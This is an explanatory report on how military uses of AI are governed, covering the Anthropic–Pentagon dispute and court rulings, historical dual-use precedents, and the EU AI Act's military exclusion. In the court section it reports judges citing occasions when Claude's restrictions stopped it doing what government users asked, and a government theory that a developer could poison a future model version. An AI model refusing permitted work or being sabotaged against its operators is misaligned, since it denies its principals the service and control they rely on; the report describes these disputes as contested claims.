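Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts to Claude on the Pentagon's systems, or alter or shut down a model after deployment. She called the policy "a purely contractual limit". If the military broke it, Anthropic would have to learn of the breach from someone else, and could then complain, sue or stop supplying new models.

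Enforcement is even weaker when anyone can download the model. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the People's Liberation Army, had used an early version of Meta's Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta said this broke its terms, but it had no way to take the model back.

### Which military uses are confirmed?

Public knowledge of military use comes from court papers, company announcements and anonymous officials, and these differ a good deal in reliability.

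| Use | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in US military operations since 2024 | Statement by a federal appeals court | Confirmed, without details |
| ChatGPT for office work and planning on GenAI.mil | OpenAI's own announcement | Confirmed for unclassified work |
| "Advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran | US military | Confirmed, but not which commercial models |
| Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, January 2026 | Press reports, partly supported by court papers | Reported |
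| Claude in the strikes on Iran, from February 2026 | Press reports | Reported |
| Llama in ChatBIT | The Chinese researchers' own paper | Confirmed as research, not as use in the field |
| DeepSeek's model in a Chinese military vehicle | Publicity from the manufacturer, Norinco | Claimed by the seller |

In an order of 8 April 2026, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), three appeals court judges wrote that the Department of War began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". This could mean anything from summarising reports to choosing targets. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that humans made the final decisions in that conflict. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*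 (Biddle, 2026) draws on records The Intercept sued to obtain about the military's close relationship with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Such records are good evidence that the companies work with the military, but a contract alone can't show what soldiers did with a model.

The Maduro case is the best supported of the reported uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post on the appeals court's later ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. But the company also gave the court press reports saying it had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software firm, about its technology's role in the raid. US forces therefore probably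 used Claude in some way, but the court papers don't establish what Claude did.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Until late 2025, Anthropic was a trusted supplier. The Pentagon's security agency had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its July 2025 agreement was to run for two years. Throughout this time, the company's terms forbade use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

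The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months from early December.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where mistakes could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was never written to address what AI makes possible. For example, an agency can lawfully buy separate commercial records of where people go and what they read, and AI could combine these into profiles of almost everyone. The company accepted that the military makes military decisions, said it had never objected to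 particular operations, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department's main argument was about authority. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February 2026 that his concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Michael said Anthropic had suggested at a December meeting that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its bans. He raised the practical worry that an officer in the middle of an operation could hardly depend on that. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more generally that decisions about war belong with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or place conditions on vital technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

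This argument is stronger against the ban on surveillance than against the ban on autonomous weapons. The weapons ban resembles a manufacturer's warning that a helicopter isn't safe above a certain altitude, and the developer probably knows the model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. The surveillance ban rests partly on a view about what the law ought to forbid. A company has no special authority on that question, but that doesn't mean it must sell its product for surveillance.

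At the same meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation that Congress created to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of sensitive systems. Alternatively, he said, he could use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. This threat weakens the usual contrast between China, where firms must help the military, and the United States, where they may choose.

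Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Civilian bodies including the Treasury, the State Department and the federal personnel office complied. Within days, Anthropic had lost much of its civilian government work over a dispute about two military uses.

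Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum by Michael. The memorandum described Claude as a black box controlled by a "hostile party" that could disable or alter it during operations. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two legal challenges on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The first law, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, from 2018, is broader and covers acts by any person.

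In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin found the sabotage theory implausible. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and officials had kept discussing Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, with the company. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

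Hegseth's announcement barred contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the government later narrowed its position. Its lawyers told the court that the supply chain risk designation wouldn't stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In April it had declined to suspend the label, citing the active conflict, and on 25 September it upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas read the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. In his view, Anthropic did this openly whenever it trained a new version of Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the Pentagon couldn't avoid new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that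 remain trapped in amber". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges also pointed to occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked.

Katsas and Lin were partly answering different questions, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the two judges disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

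His argument about training is stronger than the original fear of a hidden off switch, because developers do shape how each new model behaves. But this is true of every developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that honestly enforces its published terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology industry association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, takes the same view in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and argues that the ruling threatens ordinary licensing terms.

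The ruling left the exclusion in force. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that officials were already preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and had begun to deploy other frontier models tuned for military use. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Clearinghouse's litigation record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November. On 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had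 reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Neither court had to decide whether a language model should direct weapons or conduct mass surveillance. For now, that depends on the law and on what other suppliers negotiate. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It says the Pentagon won't use its models to direct autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei dismissed the arrangement in an internal memo as "safety theater". In the contract language OpenAI published, the limit on weapons applies where law or department policy requires human control, so the Pentagon could relax part of that limit by changing its policy.

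## How were earlier dual-use technologies governed?

Contracts like Anthropic's and OpenAI's now govern AI in some of the ways that treaties and statutes govern older dual-use technologies. Governments have had decades to write rules for nuclear energy, chemicals, spacecraft, aircraft and high-technology exports, and they made very different choices about how closely to integrate the governance of military and civilian uses.

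### Nuclear energy and the plan for a single owner

In January 1946 an American government committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how to prevent an atomic arms race without giving up atomic power. David Lilienthal chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), appeared that March and became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. The report begins with the obvious answer, a ban on the bomb, enforced by inspectors.

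The consultants rejected inspection as the main safeguard. Work on nuclear power and work on bombs follow the same steps for much of the way, so inspectors would have to determine the purpose of plants that were themselves legal. A single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take such a dreary job. They also thought an agency that only inspected would fall behind the science and be unable to look for factories that used methods it didn't know about.

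*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, excerpted by Atomic Archive, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries and companies could still run small research reactors, purify isotopes for medicine and, in time, operate power stations with fuel leased from the Authority. The advantage, according to the report, is that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". If only the Authority may mine uranium, a mine run by anyone else is a violation, and nobody has to establish what the ore was for.

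This was integrated governance in nearly its purest form. It depended on uranium being the only natural material able to sustain a chain reaction, and the consultants acknowledged that control would be vastly harder if clay or iron could also sustain one. It also depended on their mistaken belief that the Authority could "denature" fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this isn't technically possible.

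### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change was to call for guaranteed punishment of violators, which no Security Council veto could block. Zaidi and Dafoe list other changes, including a larger role for private mining companies and a survey of Soviet uranium as the first step. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan to ban and destroy atomic weapons before discussing controls.

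The UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to nothing for Baruch's proposals on 31 December, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan couldn't work without them.

Most of the public argument was about the veto, which probably mattered least. Critics pointed out at the time that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council did. The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. The United States would have learned where Soviet uranium was before giving up any bombs, and could then have withdrawn. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared this to making the Soviets show their only two cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

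Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined". Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Vaynman and Volpe find the same trade-off in later arms control. Many American officials also saw no urgent reason to surrender their monopoly because they expected it to last for years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

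The Baruch Plan's failure is weaker evidence against the feasibility of a single authority for a dual-use technology than people often claim. Gromyko's alternative, which would have banned the weapons and left civilian atomic energy in national hands, also failed that year, for much the same reasons.

### From ownership to safeguards

By the 1950s, prospectors had found so much uranium that controlling every mine was no longer practical. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes how President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953 instead offered countries nuclear know-how in return for a promise not to build weapons, and how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was to oversee the bargain without owning the industry. The programme also spread the means of making bombs. India produced the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada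 had supplied for peaceful use.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty required every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections. The model agreement for these inspections, published online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), covers nuclear material in all of a country's peaceful activities. Its sole purpose is to verify that nobody diverts the material to nuclear explosives. VCDNP (2022), a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna, defines **diversion** as using material under a peaceful-use commitment for a purpose the agreement prohibits.

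The checks resemble a financial audit. Each country divides its nuclear sites into areas and records what enters, leaves and remains in each one. Inspectors take their own measurements and calculate how much material is unaccounted for, with a margin of error. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. Inspectors aim to notice the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is eight kilograms, early enough for other countries to react. They concentrate on the stages where material is closest to being usable in a bomb, and they must protect commercial secrets. Because inspectors measure material, which is easier than judging motives, this system avoids much of what worried the consultants in 1946.

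Safeguards are a mixed arrangement in which an international agency inspects civilian industry for a military reason but has little power over the military side. The five nuclear powers offer only selected facilities for inspection. Other countries may take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that doesn't involve explosives, which in practice means submarine reactors. They must tell the agency how much material is involved and agree when safeguards will resume, but the agency doesn't approve the activity or learn classified details about it. Australia and Brazil, which both plan to have nuclear-powered submarines, have begun talks with the agency on such arrangements. South Korea's AI act exempts purely military systems without requiring a similar accounting to an outside body.

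In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries and carried out more than 3,000 on-site checks. An audit can't find material that a country never declared, as the agency learned when Iraq's secret programme was exposed in 1991. It responded with an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. According to a 2026 statement from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, the agency had concluded for only 75 countries that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use, and was still evaluating 63 others that had the protocol in force.

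Inspectors also need the country's cooperation. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran told the IAEA that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable" (IAEA, 2026). A year after the bombing, the agency was still asking what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium (Dawn, *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume*, 2026).

### Chips are a poor substitute for uranium

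*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Advanced chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make, are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. But chips emit no detectable radiation, and controlling them does nothing to contain a trained model that has already escaped.

The accounting method used for plutonium also cannot detect the copying of a model's weights. When someone steals plutonium, the remaining stock is smaller than the records show. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector could audit the data centre and find nothing missing.

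*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) adds that nuclear energy involves well-defined techniques and specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. AI doesn't have such clear boundaries. There was also no nuclear power industry to take over in 1946, but businesses everywhere already depend on AI. The diplomats of 1946 had Hiroshima in mind, whereas governments today have no comparable shared view of AI's main danger, which is one reason proposals for an AI equivalent of the IAEA have made little progress.

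### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, takes the opposite approach to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan because it outlaws the motive and leaves most operations alone. Its negotiators had little choice because, as The Ploughshares Monitor notes, they had to deal with the misuse of common household items. Banning every dangerous substance would have closed much of the chemical industry, and banning only a fixed list would have left the treaty out of date when somebody invented a new poison.

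The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with dual use through a **general-purpose criterion**. Article II, as reproduced by the legal website Lewik, counts all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also be consistent with the permitted purpose. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a cylinder meant for dropping on a town. A new nerve agent is illegal from the day someone makes it as a weapon, even if it isn't on any list. Inspectors can also check quantities, and can question a firm that has a warehouse full of ingredients but no customers for them.

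Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. They also include military uses that don't rely on poisoning people, such as toxic rocket fuel. Armies and companies therefore face the same prohibition and the same inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). This is probably the clearest example of integrated governance that governments have put into practice for a dual-use technology.

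Intentions are hard to inspect, so the convention adds three lists, called schedules, that determine what countries must declare. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, such as sarin. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which can be used to make mustard gas or ballpoint pen ink. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. Companies report production above set thresholds to their government, which declares it to the OPCW, and inspectors visit the relevant plants. Laboratories that analyse the samples must keep passing proficiency tests. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, which only guide inspections, but using it as a weapon is still illegal under the criterion.

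Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. None did so in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

The convention has done well by the standards of arms control. The United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile by July 2023. Industry had reasons to cooperate, since members promise in the preamble to promote free trade in chemicals for permitted purposes, and the convention restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. It also helped that most armies had stopped seeing chemical weapons as useful. The rules were less effective where a government still wanted them. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the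 use of chemical weapons* warns that somebody could repurpose an existing plant to make chemical weapons, or make small amounts at home.

A general-purpose criterion would suit AI better than a list of forbidden models, because it would apply regardless of who built a model or what it was first built for. Lawmakers could, for example, ban any system intended to select civilians as targets. But AI lacks two things that make the criterion work for chemicals. Governments had already agreed that nobody should fight with poison, whereas most of them want military AI and disagree about which uses to forbid. AI also has no obvious equivalent to the test of quantities. Ten tonnes of an ingredient can be suspicious when ten grams aren't, but a single copy of a general-purpose model is enough for any purpose, lawful or not.

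### Outer space

The United Nations discusses the peaceful use of space and weapons in space in separate forums. The Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, a permanent body since 1959, covers peaceful use, and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva covers weapons.

The committee's record looks much better than that of the Conference on Disarmament. Between 1967 and 1979 the committee produced five treaties, including rules on rescuing astronauts, registering spacecraft and paying for damage, and it has since agreed guidelines on space debris. The conference has had an arms race in space on its agenda since 1982 but has produced no treaty. The General Assembly voted 177 to 2 at its 2025 session, with the United States and Israel against, to ask the conference to set up a working group as soon as possible, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions,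 Decisions of Its First Committee*.

States disagree about a proposed treaty against placing weapons in orbit. Russia and China proposed a draft in 2008, and a resolution urging talks based on their updated draft passed by 123 votes to 52. The United States and its allies object that the draft has no means of verification and would allow ground-launched anti-satellite missiles.

A supporter of siloed governance could argue that separation protected the committee's practical work from the dispute over weapons. The argument has some merit, since countries agreed on astronauts and debris while arms talks stalled. But the committee also decides by consensus, and it hasn't produced a treaty since 1979 either. A joint forum might still have failed to reach an arms agreement, because anti-satellite weapons are so hard to tell apart from civilian spacecraft.

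The governance of military and civilian uses of space was never completely separate. The most important arms control rule for space, the ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit, is in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which diplomats negotiated largely in the UN committee on peaceful uses. The committee's liability treaty also covers damage caused by military satellites. Canada claimed compensation under that treaty after Kosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet naval surveillance satellite, scattered radioactive debris over its northern territory in 1978. The Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars in 1981. Liability depends on who launched an object and what damage it did, so the two countries did not have to settle whether the satellite was military.

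Space is therefore a mixed case, with separate forums for military and civilian uses but some shared law. AI differs mainly in being harder to observe. Other countries can watch a rocket launch and track what it puts into orbit, so if a satellite falls on their territory, they usually know whose it is. A government harmed by an AI system may struggle to find out which model was involved or who was running it.

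### Civil aviation

In the early 1930s, many people feared that airlines could quickly turn their aircraft into bombers. France proposed putting civil air transport under international control in 1932. Zaidi and Dafoe consider these efforts the next best historical comparison after the Baruch Plan, and like that plan, they failed. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which still governs international civil aviation, took the siloed approach.

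The Chicago Convention applies only to civil aircraft. Article 3 excludes "state aircraft", meaning those used in military, customs and police services. Classification depends on how an aircraft is being used, so an airliner that an air force uses to carry troops can count as a state aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that the convention created, sets standards for airworthiness, pilots' licences and air traffic control, but it doesn't regulate fighters.

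Military and civil aircraft share airspace, so Article 3 of the Chicago Convention requires governments to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for their own state aircraft. Each country remains in charge of its air force. In practice, military and civilian controllers exchange information, reserve areas for exercises and publish warnings to pilots.

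Governments strengthened the duty after 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines jet that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. The following year ICAO's members adopted Article 3 *bis*, an amendment requiring countries to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The amendment hasn't prevented every attack. In 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. Ukraine had closed the airspace there only up to 32,000 feet, and the airliner was flying at 33,000. ICAO's council found in 2025 that Russia had broken its obligations, which Russia denies.

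The arrangement generally works because every government wants its own airliners to be safe abroad and air traffic controllers can usually tell who is flying what from flight plans, radio calls and transponders. The duty of due regard is probably the easiest part of these precedents to copy. A parliament could exempt the army from its AI act but still require the army's own rules to protect civilians who depend on the same models, data or networks.

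The aviation test would be harder to apply to AI. It depends on what an aircraft is doing, which is usually clear because a flight is normally either military or civilian. A general-purpose model can do both kinds of work at once. The harm from a collision is also immediate and obvious, whereas the damage from a military operation that corrupts public training data, for example, might take months to appear.

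### Export controls

Governments used export controls on earlier dual-use technologies and now apply them to AI as well. A government lists goods by their technical characteristics and requires a licence to export them. Officials ask who the buyer is (the end user) and what the goods are for (the end use). They may require a signed statement from the buyer and sometimes check afterwards. Many countries also have a "catch-all" rule for goods that aren't on the list. In the European Union, for example, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities say it may be for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

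The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and has 42 members, is the main international forum for conventional arms and related technology. It keeps one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods. Members agree on the lists by consensus, but each country decides on its own export licences. The system mixes integrated and siloed governance, because officials restrict civilian trade for military reasons but have no say over how their own country's army uses the same goods.

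In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, citing China's military modernisation. The rule set thresholds for a chip's computing performance and for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer, soon offered Chinese customers a version of its chip with a data-exchange speed just below the limit. A year later the Commerce Department rewrote the thresholds to cover that version. The controls applied to civilian buyers as well as the army because US officials could not reliably tell how a chip was being used in a Chinese data centre.

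American policy has since moved partly back towards judging individual customers. In January 2026 the department said it would consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, on conditions that include checks on the buyer. Such checks can fail. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips.

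Models are harder to control than chips. In January 2025 the department added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its list, using a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, but left out models whose weights anyone could download. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule. It also warned companies that they might need a licence to supply chips or computing services if they knew the customer was training a model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. This approach restricts the supply of computing power according to the customer's purpose, so it depends heavily on what the supplier knows.

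Chip controls are most likely to work on products that very few companies can make. The Ploughshares Monitor observed in 2023 that the necessary hardware was becoming harder to obtain, particularly for non-state armed groups. But controls give a large country a strong reason to develop its own chips.

### The precedents compared

| Precedent | Approach | What helped or hurt | Where AI differs |
|---|---|---|---|
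| Nuclear plans of 1946 | Integrated: one authority for all dangerous work | Superpower rivalry; disagreement over who should disarm or open up first | No single scarce material; a large industry already exists |
| Nuclear safeguards | Mixed: inspectors audit civilian material | Measurable material; weak where countries hide it or refuse access | Copying a model leaves nothing missing |
| Chemical weapons | Integrated: one ban based on purpose | Shared rejection of the weapon; industry support | Most armies want AI; quantities reveal little |
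| Outer space | Mixed: separate forums, some shared law | Practical civilian rules; deadlock over weapons | Harder to trace damage to whoever caused it |
| Civil aviation | Siloed, with a duty of due regard | Every country needs safe skies | One model can serve both sides at once |
| Export controls | Mixed: lists plus checks on user and use | Few makers of advanced chips; smuggling and substitutes | Already in use for chips; published models escape them |

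## Why do AI laws leave out military and national security uses?

The Chicago Convention of 1944 left military aircraft out of the rules for civil aviation, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 similarly leaves out military AI. The Act applies in all 27 member states, including to foreign companies that sell there. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The bans took effect in February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses like recruitment and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, according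 to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

### What Article 2(3) excludes

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes military and national security uses. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no change to this exclusion.

The article begins with a general reservation that the Act doesn't apply to areas outside EU law and doesn't affect member states' powers over national security, even when a government gives national security work to a private company.

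Under its main rule, the Act doesn't apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. "Placing on the market" means the first supply of a system in the EU. "Putting into service" means supplying it for first use, including when an organisation builds a system for itself. The exclusion applies whether or not the user has modified the system, and whether the user is a public body or a firm.

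A final clause deals with systems that nobody has sold or put into service in the EU. The Act normally covers a foreign provider if people in the EU use the system's output. Without this clause, an American firm that ran its software in the United States and sent only the results to a French intelligence service might have to comply with the Act.

In effect, the exemption applies separately to each sale and each use. The phrase "where and in so far" limits the effect of "exclusively", so a single civilian customer does not bring a system under the Act for everyone. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, part of the Act's preamble, a company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must make it comply with the Act, but an army can still use that system for military purposes outside the Act. An army's military use of a product sold for civilian use is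 also outside the Act. If someone uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm that the EU AI Act's exclusion for military and national security uses depends on what an AI system is used for, not on who uses it. A contractor working for an intelligence service can therefore be exempt, and an army isn't automatically exempt. A defence ministry that used AI to rank applicants for civilian accounting jobs would probably struggle to call this a military purpose. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exclusion means.

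The Act doesn't define any of the three excluded purposes. For national security, the guidelines use a definition from *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment on phone and internet records. The definition covers protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. It doesn't cover road safety or the running of the courts.

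### Four examples

If a contractor develops target-recognition software only for an army, the sale and the army's use are both outside the EU's AI Act. While the Act was being negotiated, ECNL (2022), a legal centre that works with civil society groups, asked whether the exclusion would also cover software that a firm built before any government ordered it. The final wording suggests that it would, because the exclusion depends on the purpose for which the firm sells the system and doesn't mention a public contract.

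ECNL also asked about peacekeeping and other missions that don't involve lethal force. Recital 24 refers to lethal force and to "other AI systems in the context of military and defence activities", so the Act probably excludes peacekeeping as well. It does cover humanitarian work. If army medics used their casualty-sorting software on civilians after an earthquake, that use would fall under the Act, which lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk.

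If a developer sells a chatbot to businesses and then licenses it to an army, the army's military use is outside the Act, but the developer still has duties for the civilian product. The wording of Article 2(3) complicates this, because it mentions only "AI systems", whereas nearby paragraphs on research and testing mention "AI systems or AI models". A model is the trained network, and a system is the product around it. The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, assessing serious risks.

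On a literal reading, a military licence doesn't remove the duties that apply to the model. This hardly matters if the model is also on the civilian market, since the developer has to meet those duties anyway. It could matter for a large model that a company trained only for armed forces. The company might rely on the article's general reservation for national security, but it isn't clear that this would succeed.

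If an army gives border police drone software that finds people at night, the EU AI Act applies from then on, because border policing is normally a law enforcement or public security purpose. The Act also covers the activities of Frontex, the EU's border agency. Its list of high-risk uses, which Springlex (2024) reproduces in part, includes systems that assess whether a person poses a security risk or a risk of irregular migration, and systems that detect people during border control.

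The police must check that the software complies before they use it. If they change its purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, they can legally become its "provider", with a manufacturer's duties. They might then have to document training data they have never seen and the army has classified. The high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, and public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance.

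For *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) interviewed people who disagree about how serious this problem is. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, thinks a check at this stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or what they assumed. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, replied that military systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Both may be right, since an army would certainly test whether the software finds people in the dark but would have less reason to test whether it mistakes families for smugglers.

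The Commission's guidelines give the example of a company that offers a face recognition system for both law enforcement and national security. The company must make the system comply with the AI Act, even though the Act doesn't apply when an intelligence service uses it for national security. The service therefore gets civilian safeguards that the Act wouldn't require in a system made only for national security. Besliu gives a possible real case, IndraMind, which the Spanish company Indra intends for both defence operations and civil infrastructure.

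In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou predicts that suppliers to both markets will have to build at least two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. That seems too strong, since a company could sell the compliant version to everyone. A second version makes sense only if the civilian requirements interfere with military use or cost more than they are worth. Vogiatzoglou herself doubts that systems made only for national security would be profitable.

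A company might try to avoid the Act by labelling a product with both military and civilian uses "for military use only". The Commission's draft high-risk guidelines don't cover this case, but under them a provider can't escape the high-risk duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes those uses. A regulator would presumably treat a false military label the same way.

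### How national security got into the text

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes, as EDRi noted at the time. The Council of the EU (2021), where national governments negotiate EU laws, soon added national security in a compromise text. It cited Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". According to ARTICLE 19's *AI development for military, national security must uphold rights*, seven other organisations endorsed ECNL's proposals on the exemptions.

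Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, drew on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022, France's representative told the others that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that the Council's position that day exempted the military, defence and national security, as several governments wanted. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed France at a later meeting.

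The European Parliament's negotiators resisted, but the governments won in the final talks in December 2023. "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it," a source in the Parliament told the reporters.

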